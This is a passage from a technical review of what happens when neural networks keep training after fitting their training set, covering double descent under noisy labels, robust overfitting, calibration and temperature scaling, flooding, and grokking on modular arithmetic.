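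Robustness to adversarial changes improved more clearly. For each network and dataset, Papyan and colleagues took 100 test images and used DeepFool to estimate the smallest change that would alter the predicted class. They divided the size of that change by the size of the image and averaged the results. Between the first epoch at zero error and the last, this ratio rose by a median of 0.0252 and a mean of 0.2452, so a few combinations must have gained far more than the rest. Most of the improvement over the whole run came after the networks had reached zero error. Multiplying all the logits by a constant does not move the boundary between classes, so larger logits alone cannot explain it. Jeffares and van der Schaar's position paper *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) cites newer work by Prieto and others in which robustness also kept improving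 after validation performance had levelled off.

### Test error that falls, rises and falls again

With noisy labels, the changes are larger and go in both directions. In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) replaced 20% of CIFAR-10's training labels with random wrong ones, kept fixed throughout training. They trained ResNet-18 networks of different widths for up to 4,000 epochs with data augmentation and measured the error on correctly labelled test images.

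The smallest networks never fitted the training set, and their test error fell throughout. In medium-sized networks, which could barely fit it, test error fell and then rose, so stopping early was best. In large networks, test error fell, rose to a peak near the point where training error approached zero, and then fell again. Nakkiran and colleagues called this last pattern epoch-wise double descent. They saw it with several optimizers and step-size schedules, but not in any of the clean-label settings they checked, which included image classifiers and translation models.

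Most of the rise in test error happens before the network reaches 100% training accuracy, and the second fall, if there is one, happens largely in the terminal phase. A run on noisy labels that has just reached full training accuracy may therefore be near its highest test error. The options are then to return to a much earlier checkpoint or to train for much longer.

### Why networks fit wrong labels last

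Correct labels reinforce one another. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images of frogs. If 20% of the labels are wrong, about 4,000 of these images are still labelled "frog", and about 111 are given each of the other nine labels. Any feature that frogs share therefore pushes the network towards "frog" far more strongly than towards any other class. To fit a frog labelled "truck", the network has to use details peculiar to that image, which few other examples help it learn.

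Once the network has fitted the correct labels, the remaining training signal comes mainly from the mislabelled examples. Under cross-entropy, each example's gradient on the logit of its label has a magnitude of one minus the probability that the network gives that label. If 40,000 correctly labelled images have reached a probability of 0.99, these magnitudes add up to 400. For 10,000 mislabelled images whose labels still have probabilities near zero, they add up to nearly 10,000. Fitting the wrong labels can change the network's predictions for similar images that it used to classify correctly.

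A network that had learned the correct rule perfectly would score only 80% on these training labels, so the rise from 80% to 100% would come entirely from memorizing wrong labels. In recent measurements, real networks also learned the rule before memorizing the wrong labels, though the two stages were less cleanly separated. For *A Topological Signature of Learning under Noisy Labels*, Sun, Mo and colleagues (2026) selected a quarter or a half of CIFAR-10's labels for random reassignment and trained ResNet-18 networks. At epoch 50, the networks predicted the original, correct label for 71–79% of the mislabelled images the researchers checked, and the assigned wrong label for 7–11%.

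Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026), in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, followed the process for much longer, using fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 with 30% wrong labels. Their largest network learned only from the correctly labelled images for about 100 epochs. It then fitted the wrong labels, and test loss rose until about epoch 7,000. After that, test loss fell, although the network continued to fit the wrong labels well. (Test loss can rise without a loss of accuracy, so these dates may not match the turning points in test error.)

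In this network, the average features of correctly and incorrectly labelled images of the same class grew apart, especially in the later layers. Test images that the network classified correctly had features like those of the correctly labelled training images, and the ones it got wrong had features like those of the mislabelled images. Kubo and colleagues infer that the network learned to handle the mislabelled images separately from the general rule. This separation is not enough to produce double descent, because their middle-sized network separated the two groups about as well and showed none.

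### Why test error can fall again

Nakkiran and colleagues explained the peak in terms of effective model complexity, the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit with almost no error. Training for longer increases this number. When it roughly equals the size of the training set, there is effectively only one way to fit every label, and fitting wrong labels distorts the network's predictions elsewhere. When it is much larger, there are many ways to fit the same labels, and training can find one that limits this distortion. They describe this explanation as an intuition and do not define "much larger".

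Heckel and Yilmaz (2020), in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, proposed that the curve is a sum of several ordinary overfitting curves, each with its minimum at a different time. They proved this for linear regression, where feature i adds approximately

S(1 − a)^(2t) + V(1 − (1 − a)^t)²

to the test error after t steps. S is the feature's contribution to the correct answer, V measures the noise in the labels, and a is the step size multiplied by the feature's variance. The first term shrinks as the model learns the feature, while the second grows as it fits noise.

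In their two-feature example, S is 2.25 for both features, but a is 0.05 for one and 0.001125 for the other. Setting V to 2 for illustration gives:

| Step | Error from fast feature | Error from slow feature | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 4.50 |
| 16 | 1.06 | 2.17 | 3.23 |
| 80 | 1.94 | 1.89 | 3.83 |
| 670 | 2.00 | 1.06 | 3.06 |
| No limit | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |

By step 80, the model has overfitted the fast feature and barely begun to learn the slow one. The error later falls because the model learns the slow feature, while the overfitting of the fast one remains. With enough further training the error rises again, so a second fall doesn't mean that longer training is always better. If the slow feature has a step size about 44 times larger, both features' errors reach their minimum near step 15, and their sum drops to 2.12, lower than at any point in the table.

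Experiments on real networks favour this explanation over one based only on how many examples the network can fit. Heckel and Yilmaz removed the double descent in a five-layer convolutional network by giving its last layer a smaller step size, which also improved the best accuracy early stopping could reach. A smaller step size in the later half of a ResNet-18 also removed it. Stephenson and Lee (2021), in *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, took a ResNet-18 at different points in training and replaced its last-layer weights with an approximation to their fully trained values. The peak disappeared at every noise level they tried, up to 40%, and with noisy labels the test error was lower than under standard training. The number of examples the network could fit still grew past the size of the training set, so that alone cannot cause a peak.

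In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) trained a separate linear classifier on the last-layer features at intervals during a run with noisy labels. This classifier predicted the correct labels more accurately than the network's own last layer did, so the features held information that the network was not using. But the earlier layers matter too, because the features of different classes became harder to separate while test accuracy was falling. In the recovery that followed, the noisy labels influenced the last layer's updates more than the correct ones did. These findings explain the fall in accuracy better than they explain the recovery. They also suggest a quick test of whether to replace the last layer. If a new linear classifier, trained on the same features with a small set of trusted labels, clearly beats the network on held-out data, replacing the last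 layer may help more than training for more epochs.

### How many wrong labels it takes

Stephenson and Lee varied the share of wrong labels in CIFAR-10 from zero to 10% and averaged each setting over 10 random seeds. For a ResNet-18 of standard width, the best time to stop training depended on the share of wrong labels.

| Wrong labels | Test error during training | Lowest test error |
|---|---|---|
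| None | Falls throughout | At the end |
| 2.5% | Small peak, about as large as the random jitter | At the end |
| 5% | Falls, rises, falls | At the end |
| 10% | Falls, rises, falls | Before the rise |

At the levels in the middle of the table, an ordinary early-stopping rule, which ends training after several epochs without improvement, would stop during the rise and miss the better result at the end. The same rule works at 10%. In a network about 1.4 times as wide, the range of levels at which the last epoch was best extended to 7.5%, while much narrower networks showed little or no double descent at any level.

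These percentages will not transfer directly to other runs. With 10% wrong labels, Nakkiran and colleagues, using Adam, reported that the final error could be lower than the first minimum. Stephenson and Lee, using SGD with settings they had tuned themselves, found it higher. The lower threshold is also imprecise. *Training Scale-Invariant Neural Networks on the Sphere Can Happen in Three Regimes* (2022) reports that test error and sharpness peaked at about the same time with 20% noise, and that both peaks remained faintly visible with clean labels.

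### Adversarial training is a harder case

In adversarial training, the software alters each training image to raise the network's loss as much as it can within a small limit, then updates the weights on the altered image. The aim is to improve robust accuracy, which is accuracy on test images that an attacker has altered in the same way. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) found that continuing to fit the training set greatly reduced robust accuracy, an effect known as robust overfitting. It occurred on SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, both when the limit applied to the change in each pixel and when it applied to the overall size of the change.

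In adversarially trained networks, none of the classical and modern remedies tested for overfitting, including regularization and data augmentation, improved significantly on early stopping when used alone. Double descent curves also appeared in these networks, but they did not explain the overfitting. Waiting for a second fall in test error is therefore unlikely to help, and the sensible default is to keep the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy on held-out images. Finding it requires running the attack on those images throughout training, because accuracy on unaltered images does not measure robustness.

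The improvement in robustness that Papyan and colleagues measured does not contradict this. They trained their networks on unaltered images and measured how far, on average, an image had to be altered before its predicted class changed. Adversarial training is a much harder task because the network has to fit a whole neighbourhood around every training image, and it can learn to resist attacks on those images but not on new ones.

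Robust overfitting is avoidable in principle. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, proved that if the classes are well separated and the allowed changes to the inputs are suitably small, large networks exist that have almost no adversarial training error and still generalize robustly. The required size depends on how smooth the target function is. The proof constructs such networks but does not show that training finds them.

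### Do growing margins explain the gains?

Margins keep growing after full accuracy, and Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Demystifying the Generalization Behaviors When Neural Collapse Emerges*, used this to explain the accuracy gains in the 2020 study. They derived an upper bound on test error. For equally large classes and a network that fits every training example, it has the form, up to constants and a term for the confidence level,

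average over classes y of Σ [R/γ + √(log(log₂(4K/γ))/N)],

where the sum runs over every other class y′. Here γ is the margin between classes y and y′, N is the number of training examples per class, and K is the largest difference between two logits that any network under consideration can produce. R is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well those networks could match random labels. With R and K fixed, a larger γ makes both terms smaller.

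But R and K can also grow when the weights grow. Doubling the last layer's weights doubles every margin without changing any prediction, so test error stays the same. The set of networks under consideration must now include the doubled one. If the whole set doubles in scale, R and K double too, and the bound is unchanged. The bound can tighten only if the margin grows relative to the size of the weights.

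The bound is also too loose to be informative about ordinary networks. If the networks under consideration can fit random labels on N examples with margin γ, then R is at least γ, so R/γ is at least 1, and an error rate can't exceed 1 anyway. Zhang and colleagues showed that standard image classifiers can fit random labels completely. Further training then widens the margins on those labels too. A useful bound would have to exclude such networks, for example by limiting the size of the weights.

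Gao and colleagues' own experiments are evidence against using margins to predict test accuracy. They trained networks that all reached 100% training accuracy, nearly minimal loss and neural collapse, but they assigned the classes to different corners of the symmetric arrangement or rotated the arrangement. Test accuracy differed greatly between these networks. The researchers suggest that it matters which classes end up in which positions, and the size of the margin on the training set does not capture this. The three falls in the 2020 table are further evidence, since training loss was still heading towards zero in those runs. Margin growth may contribute to the usual small gain in test accuracy, but it cannot be used to predict whether a particular run will improve.

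### What separates the runs that gain from the runs that lose

The evidence is strongest for label noise, because researchers have added and removed it while keeping the rest of the set-up the same. Chou and colleagues found that double descent disappeared when they removed the wrong labels. They call training with added noise non-standard, which is fair for a curated benchmark, but real-world labels often contain errors. Rechecking a few hundred random training labels by hand gives a rough estimate of the error rate and costs little compared with a long training run. The falls in accuracy in the 2020 study were all on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and Stephenson and Lee note that CIFAR-100 has far more wrong or ambiguous labels than CIFAR-10. Noise could explain some of those falls, though VGG gained on both datasets.

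The amount of data per parameter also matters, but the ratio alone is a poor guide to whether test loss will recover. The three networks of Kubo and colleagues had about 14.4, 9.2 and 3.7 million weights for 50,000 images, and all fitted the noisy labels about equally well. Only the largest showed a second fall in test loss. Over a million epochs, the smallest overfitted and the middle one neither worsened nor recovered. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) found that convolutional networks trained with 20% wrong labels could not reduce their test error within 4,000 epochs if their base width was below 15. More data and stronger augmentation give the network more to fit, which moves the peak in test error towards larger models, so a network that recovers on a small dataset may not recover on a bigger one. If a run only just reaches full training accuracy by the end of its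 schedule, the network is probably close to the minimum size for recovery, and an earlier checkpoint is the safer choice.

Regularization can keep a network from fitting the wrong labels. Jeffares and van der Schaar argue that double descent should not appear under appropriate regularization, including early stopping. They say this may be why it is generally absent from studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size. Their argument is mostly about model size, so it applies only indirectly to training time. Regularization also has to be strong enough to prevent double descent. Nakkiran and colleagues still saw epoch-wise double descent in a convolutional network with a weight decay of 0.0005, the value Papyan and colleagues used on most of their datasets.

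The step-size schedule determines when all this happens. Nakkiran and colleagues saw double descent with a constant step size, with gradual decay, and with cuts made when training loss stalled. The peak moved with the point at which the network fitted its training set, so epoch counts from one run are of little use in another. Kubo and colleagues used a very small step size of 0.00001, and the second fall began only after training for 20 times as long as a 350-epoch run. Someone who stops at epoch 350 because test loss is rising cannot tell from that curve alone whether it would have fallen later.

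## Checking whether the network has become overconfident

After a network reaches full training accuracy, its test loss can climb for thousands of epochs while its test accuracy stays level or even improves. This happens because the norm of the weights keeps growing, which makes the network more confident in all its predictions, including the wrong ones. Its probabilities may then no longer match how often it is right, which matters to anyone who uses them as well as the predicted classes.

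### How loss rises while accuracy stays level

Suppose a two-class network classifies 95 of 100 test items correctly with margin m, and gets the other 5 wrong with margin −m. A correct item has a loss of log(1 + e^−m). A wrong one has a loss of log(1 + e^m), which equals m + log(1 + e^−m). The average loss is therefore

log(1 + e^−m) + 0.05m.

As m grows, the first term shrinks towards zero and the second grows without limit. The sum is smallest where 1/(1 + e^m) = 0.05, which gives m = log 19, or about 2.94. At that margin the network's confidence is 95%, the same as its accuracy.

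| Margin m | Confidence | Accuracy | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 95% | 0.363 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 95% | 0.199 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 95% | 0.257 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 95% | 0.500 |

As a linear classifier's weights lengthen late in training, it moves down this table. Soudry and colleagues proved that if the maximum-margin classifier gets even one validation example wrong, the validation loss eventually grows at least as fast as log t, the rate at which the weights lengthen. They saw the same pattern in their 4,000-epoch CIFAR-10 run:

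| Epoch | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 100 | 0.55 | 10.4% |
| 200 | 0.77 | 11.1% |
| 400 | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 1.18 | 8.9% |

In this table, the epoch with the lowest loss has the highest error. If the misclassified images account for nearly all the loss at epoch 4,000, their average loss is about 13, which corresponds to a probability of roughly two in a million for the correct class. The average loss of the images misclassified at epoch 50 was at most 4.2.

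### Measuring calibration

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the test predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin B by its share of the n predictions:

ECE = Σ (|B|/n) × |accuracy(B) − confidence(B)|.

In the example above, all the predictions fall into one bin, so the ECE is 0.3 percentage points at a margin of 3 and 5 points at a margin of 10.

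ECE uses absolute differences, so it does not show whether a network is overconfident or underconfident, and comparing average confidence with accuracy helps show which. ECE also depends on the choice of bins. A network with a low ECE is not necessarily useful. With ten equally common classes, a network that gave every class a probability of 10% would be perfectly calibrated, but its predictions would be no better than chance.

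ECE is easier to interpret alongside the error rate. If a network is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. Confidence can't exceed 100%, so the ECE can't exceed the error rate. An ECE of 5% is therefore the worst possible result for such a network with 95% accuracy, but a modest one at 65% accuracy, where the ECE could be as high as 35%.

This measurement requires held-out data. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, its training ECE equals 100% minus its average confidence, so it shrinks towards zero as the margins grow. In *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026) found an extreme case. When they trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with the Muon optimizer, its training ECE fell almost to zero while its test ECE stayed high.

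### Overconfidence in older and newer models

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) drew attention to the problem in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. On CIFAR-100, an older five-layer network had an ECE of 4.85%, while a 110-layer ResNet had an ECE of 16.53%. They also tracked a version of that ResNet during training. Test loss and test error both dropped when the schedule cut the step size at epoch 250. The loss then rose for the rest of the run, while the error kept falling, from 29% to 27%. They attributed the rising loss to confidence that continues to grow after a network has fitted its training set.

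Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, found the same pattern in newer models. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, validation ECE was lowest around epoch 60 of 200, and it rose afterwards while accuracy improved slightly. A vision transformer and a fine-tuned language model, Llama3-8B, behaved similarly. At the end of ordinary training, Xie and colleagues measured:

| Model and test set | Accuracy | ECE | ECE as a share of the error rate |
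|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 94.57% | 3.36% | 62% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 76.75% | 9.19% | 40% |
| ResNet-50, Tiny-ImageNet | 64.45% | 5.54% | 16% |
| Llama3-8B, ARC-Challenge | 81.31% | 17.24% | 92% |
| Llama3-8B, ARC-Easy | 92.81% | 6.54% | 91% |
| Llama3-8B, SciQ | 93.40% | 6.42% | 97% |

On the last three test sets, which contain multiple-choice science questions, the fine-tuned language model was about as overconfident as it could be, given its accuracy. On ARC-Challenge, it answered fewer than 82% of the questions correctly, but its average confidence was about 98.6% if it was overconfident in every bin.

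Language models that have had only pretraining are usually much better calibrated than classifiers. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that every such model tested was well calibrated when answering without written reasoning. It attributes this to how developers decide when to stop training. Developers of language models watch the test loss and stop before it rises, while people who train classifiers watch the error rate and often continue past that point.

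In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested three newer designs of image classifiers on ImageNet (ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT) and found all three underconfident. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 9.4%, while an older vision transformer had an accuracy of 81.8% and an ECE of 3.8%. The newer models had extensive pretraining and stronger regularization, which may have kept their margins small. Hekler and colleagues compared finished models, so their results can't show how calibration changed during training.

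### What theory says about stopping early

Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) proved in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* that early stopping can give well-calibrated probabilities where unlimited training cannot. Their result is for logistic regression, a linear classifier trained with two-class cross-entropy. They assume that the inputs x follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and finite total variance, and that a true weight vector w* gives each label y (+1 or −1) the probability 1/(1 + e^(−y x·w*)). They focus on the case where the labels are noisy enough that even the best classifier gets a constant share of new examples wrong, and where the inputs vary in at least as many directions as there are training examples, which lets a linear classifier fit every training label, including the noisy ones.

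The excess logistic risk is the expected loss on new data minus the lowest expected loss that any weights could achieve. If training stops at a well-chosen time, the excess risk goes to zero as the training set grows, and the predicted probabilities approach the true ones. If gradient descent runs forever on a fixed training set, the expected loss on new data goes to infinity, and the calibration error stays above a positive constant.

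The proof for early stopping is simplest when w* has finite length. Gradient descent starts from zero and stops once its training loss is as low as that of w*. Up to the last step before it stops, the weights are no farther from w* than they were at the start, so they are at most twice as long as w*. Low training loss and short weights together imply a low loss on new data.

Wu and colleagues also compared classification error, which does not depend on the length of the weights. Here they assume that the labels depend on only a few directions in the inputs, and that the inputs vary in somewhat more directions than there are examples (on the order of n log n for n examples). Any classifier that fits every training label then has an error rate that exceeds the best possible rate by at least a constant times 1/√(log n). Halving that bound requires raising n to the fourth power, for example from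 a thousand examples to a trillion. Reaching a small excess error this way takes exponentially many examples, while early stopping needs only polynomially many. When w* has finite length, the slower of their two bounds for early stopping implies that about 16 times as many examples halve the upper limit on excess error, ignoring logarithmic factors.

The stopping time in these proofs depends on w*, which is unknown in practice, so the theorems describe the best time to stop but don't give a rule for finding it. The model is also linear, with fixed features, but its prediction about probabilities matches what happens in deep networks. Its prediction about accuracy fits runs with noisy labels better than clean image benchmarks, where test error usually kept falling slightly after the network fitted its training set.

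### Correcting confidence after training

Temperature scaling is the easiest remedy for overconfidence. It divides all the logits by a single number T, the temperature, chosen after training to minimize cross-entropy on held-out examples. In the example with 95 correct items, a temperature of 3.4 reduces margins of 10 to 2.94 and lowers the loss from 0.500 to 0.199. Temperature scaling doesn't change the network's weights or features. It also leaves the predicted classes and accuracy unchanged, because the largest logit stays the largest. But a rule that depends on a confidence threshold, such as sending uncertain scans to a doctor, will give different results.

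Guo and colleagues found that this one number was often enough. It lowered the ResNet's ECE on CIFAR-100 from 16.53% to 1.26%, and that of a DenseNet on ImageNet from 6.28% to 1.99%. Fitting the number took a fraction of a second. More flexible corrections could make calibration worse: a full matrix fitted to transform the 100 logits of the CIFAR-100 ResNet overfitted the validation set and raised the ECE to 25.49%.

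Temperature scaling also helps to explain why a validation loss is rising. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) splits the loss into calibration error, which the best possible adjustment of the probabilities would remove, and refinement error, which would remain. At a margin of 10, the example's loss of 0.500 consists of about 0.301 of calibration error and 0.199 of refinement error. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the two parts reached their minimums at different epochs, and neither was at its minimum at the epoch with the lowest total loss.

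Berta and colleagues use the validation loss after temperature scaling to estimate the refinement error. If the ordinary validation loss rises but the loss after scaling does not, the network has mainly become overconfident, and a new temperature will largely correct this. A rise in the loss after scaling suggests that the network is getting worse at telling the classes apart, which changing the temperature cannot fix.

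Temperature scaling needs held-out examples that resemble the data the network will process in use. On ordinary ImageNet images, Hekler and colleagues used it to reduce ConvNeXt's ECE from 9.4% to 1.6%. On heavily corrupted images, the adjustment fitted to clean images raised EVA's ECE by 1.8 percentage points at the second-highest level of corruption and by 3.4 at the highest. EVA had been underconfident on clean images, so the adjustment increased its confidence. But corruption lowered EVA's accuracy more than its confidence, which already offset part of the underconfidence, and the added confidence made it overconfident.

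### Limiting confidence during training

Label smoothing, weight decay and flooding act on the weights during training, so they alter the features as well as the probabilities and can change which class the network predicts. Using them on a finished network means training it again. They may also add little to calibration if temperature scaling will be applied anyway. Berta and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Wang and others that changing the training loss can improve calibration measured before such a correction, but not after it.

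With ten classes and a strength of 0.1, label smoothing sets a target of 91% for the correct class and 1% for each of the others, so larger margins eventually raise the training loss. The right strength depends on the accuracy the network will reach, since a 91% target is too low for a network that is right 95% of the time. In Xie and colleagues' tests, label smoothing cut ECE on CIFAR-100 from 9.19% to 3.96% with almost no change in accuracy, but raised it on CIFAR-10 from 3.36% to 3.74%. For Llama3-8B on ARC-Challenge, ECE fell only from 17.24% to 15.23%, and accuracy dropped by 1.5 percentage points.

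Weight decay limits confidence by keeping the weights small. Guo and colleagues found that a ResNet's calibration kept improving as they increased weight decay well past the setting that gave the best accuracy. Weight decay and early stopping are closely related. Wu and colleagues showed that, for any smooth convex loss, the weight vector after t steps of size η is at most 45 degrees from the solution under a squared-length penalty of strength 1/(ηt). The lengths of the two vectors differ by a factor of at most 3.415.

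Flooding sets a floor under the training loss. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2020), in *Do We Need Zero Training Loss After Achieving Zero Training Error?*, replaced the loss J with

|J − b| + b,

where b is the chosen flood level. When a batch's loss is above b, training proceeds as usual. When it is below b, the gradient changes sign and the update pushes the loss back up. The change takes one line of code. If every training example had the same two-class margin, a flood level of 0.051 would hold that margin near log 19. Real margins vary, and flooding controls only their effect on the average loss, so individual examples can still become extremely confident.

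Flooding helped most when labels were noisy. On three synthetic datasets with 10% of the labels flipped, it raised final test accuracy by 5 to 7 percentage points. Part of that gain was available from early stopping alone, and with early stopping in both arms the advantage was between 1 and 4 points. Results on image benchmarks with their original labels were more mixed:

| Dataset and network, final epoch | Without flooding | With flooding |
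|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 98.45% | 98.76% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 92.38% | 92.78% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-44 | 75.38% | 75.31% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-44 with augmentation and step-size cuts | 88.05% | 89.61% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-44 | 46.00% | 45.83% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-44 with augmentation and step-size cuts | 63.38% | 63.70% |

Flooding lowered test loss in most settings, which suggests less overconfidence, though Ishida and colleagues' main results do not include expected calibration error. The networks often still classified every training example correctly at the best flood level. The main drawback was that finding this level required a separate 500-epoch run for each of 11 candidates between 0 and 0.10. For a ResNet-18 trained on SVHN with weight decay, the best level found was zero, which is the same as not using flooding.

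## Deciding whether to wait for delayed generalization

In most of the runs described so far, test accuracy changed by a few points at most after the network had fitted its training set. But some small networks trained on arithmetic fit every training example while their test accuracy is still at chance. It stays there for many times as long as the fitting took, then rises to nearly 100%. Researchers call this grokking, and anyone who stopped at full training accuracy would miss it. Many networks in that position never generalize, however, so whether to wait depends on what causes the delay and whether that process is still running.

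### The original observation

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in tables for operations such as division modulo 97, where only the remainder after dividing by 97 counts. The network receives each number as an unrelated symbol, so it cannot use the digits. The division table has 97 × 96 = 9,312 entries, and the network trained on half of them.

Training accuracy was close to perfect before step 1,000. Validation accuracy showed very little sign of generalization until step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. At the experiments' usual batch size of 512, a million steps is about 110,000 passes through the training set. The researchers turned weight decay off for this run to emphasize how late generalization can begin. In most other runs they used AdamW with a step size of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1. On their comparison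 task, weight decay more than halved the training data needed to generalize within 100,000 steps, compared with most other changes they tried.

The delay depends heavily on how much of the task's full table is used for training. For composing permutations of five objects, the table has 14,400 entries. With about 25–30% of them in the training set, removing another 1% raised the median time to 99% validation accuracy by 40–50%. At that rate, removing 5% would make the wait five to eight times as long. The time needed to fit the training set hardly changed. With much larger training sets, training and validation accuracy rose almost together.

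The network did not generalize on some tables within the training budget. One was x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, where it failed even when trained on 95% of the entries. Power and colleagues remark that such a table is effectively random to the network. Training accuracy is perfect both in a run like this and in one that is about to grok, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

### What might cause the delay

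*Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) traced the delay to the size of the weights. Training loss plotted against the weight norm is typically L-shaped, low at every norm above a certain level, while test loss is U-shaped, low only in the middle. A network with large initial weights can therefore fit its training data at a norm where test loss is high, and weight decay then has to shrink the weights towards the bottom of the U.

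One can estimate how long weight decay takes to shrink the weights. AdamW's decoupled weight decay multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the step size and λ is the decay strength. With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, the factor is 0.999. If the loss gradient is negligible, the weight norm halves in (ln 2)/0.001, or about 693 steps, and falls tenfold in about 2,300. With λ = 0.01, halving takes about 69,300 steps. In practice, the loss gradient usually pushes the weights away from zero, which slows the shrinking.

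Liu and colleagues used this explanation to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it on algorithmic data. This is good evidence that shrinking weights can cause the delay, but they cannot be the only cause, because Power and colleagues also saw the delay in a million-step run without weight decay.

Varma and colleagues (2023) proposed a reason why weight decay would favour the general solution. In their account, a network contains two circuits, or groups of weights that together produce an answer. One circuit stores the training answers and the other computes them. With enough training examples, the computing circuit produces equally large logits from smaller weights, so weight decay gradually makes the network rely on it more. This depends on the number of examples because the storing circuit needs more weight for each one, while the computing circuit needs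 the same weight for any number. Below some critical number, the storing circuit needs less weight than the computing circuit, so weight decay does not favour a switch.

This account makes the unusual prediction that a network that has already grokked should go back to memorizing if training continues on too few examples. Varma and colleagues observed this and called it ungrokking. Their account also fits the steep dependence on data in the permutation task. But because it relies on weight decay, it also does not explain the million-step run.

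Nanda and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered a network that had learned addition modulo 113. The network represents each number a as an angle, 2πka/113, for a few frequencies k. It adds the angles for a and b using trigonometric identities, then computes the logit for each candidate answer c from terms of the form cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113). Each term reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, trained a transformer on the same task, and its main frequencies were equivalent to 6, 16 and 49. An answer that is 30 too large scores 0.998 at frequency 49, nearly the maximum, but only 0.014 at frequency 16 and −0.83 at frequency 6, so its total is lower than the correct answer's.

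Nanda and colleagues found that this circuit formed gradually while test accuracy was still poor. Test accuracy rose sharply later, during a clean-up stage in which weight decay removed the memorized answers. Prakash and Martin's measurements support the finding that the circuit formed gradually. When their network had a test accuracy of 13%, the main frequencies already held about 28% of the energy in the vectors that represent the numbers, compared with about 5% if the energy had been spread evenly over all frequencies. At 100% test accuracy, they held 89%. A network can therefore make progress while its test accuracy stays flat, though researchers could see this progress here only because they already knew what the finished solution looks like.

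Kumar et al. (2024) and Lyu et al. (2024) attribute the delay to a late change in the network's features. The network starts in the kernel regime, where its features hardly change, and it can fit the training data even if those features suit the task badly. Test accuracy rises when the features finally change. In Lyu et al.'s analysis, large initial weights keep the network in the kernel regime and weak weight decay eventually moves it out. Kumar et al. showed that the shift can also happen without weight decay, which gives their explanation an advantage over those based on weight norm.

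Grokking does not require changing features either. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it in linear regression and Gaussian processes, two statistical methods that don't use neural networks. They also induced it on algorithmic data by adding input dimensions containing spurious information. In *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, Gning and Dohmatob (2026) argue that distinct mechanisms can produce similar learning curves, which is the most plausible reading of the evidence as a whole. In each mechanism, the model has a quick way to fit the training data and a slower way to generalize, and the length of the wait depends on the slower one.

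### How long the delay lasts

Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, proved that a ridge regression model with more features than training examples can fit its training data early, keep a high error on new data for a long time, and eventually generalize. Ridge regression is linear regression with a penalty on the squared length of the weights.

In the simplest case, the correct output is always zero and the weights start at random values. The training examples constrain the weights in only as many directions as there are examples, and in those directions the loss gradient quickly drives the weights to zero. In all other directions, only weight decay shrinks them, by a factor of 1 − ηλ per step. Suppose η = 0.1, λ = 0.001 and the loss has a curvature of 1 in every constrained direction. The training error then falls a hundredfold in about 22 steps, while the test error from the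 unconstrained directions takes about 23,000 steps to fall as far. Halving λ doubles the longer time and barely affects the shorter one, so a small enough λ can make the delay arbitrarily long, and with λ = 0 this error never shrinks.

The general theorem covers any target that the model's fixed features can represent, given enough examples and features. Xu and colleagues also found that the training settings affected the delay in small nonlinear networks in qualitatively the same way.

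Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, propose a formula for networks trained with weight decay:

delay ≈ constant × (1/γ) × log(V_mem/V_post).

V_mem is the squared weight norm when the network first fits its training data, and V_post is the squared norm after grokking. The contraction rate γ equals ηλ, the step size times the weight decay, for SGD and is at least that large for AdamW. Over 293 runs, mostly on modular arithmetic, the delay was close to inversely proportional to both the weight decay and the step size. The ratio V_mem/V_post ranged from 7.5 to 28.5. With ηλ = 0.001, the fitted contraction rate for AdamW was 0.00141. If the delay is a constant times log(V_mem/V_post)/γ and the constant is 1, these values give a delay of about 1,400 to 2,400 steps.

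The formula also accounts for some runs without a delay. In sparse parity, the network has to decide whether a few particular bits in a long string contain an odd number of ones. In all 15 sparse parity runs, the weight norm was higher at the end than when the network first fitted its data, and there was no delay. SGD failed to grok at the settings where AdamW grokked reliably. Truong and colleagues' explanation is that the weight decay was too strong for SGD to memorize the data.

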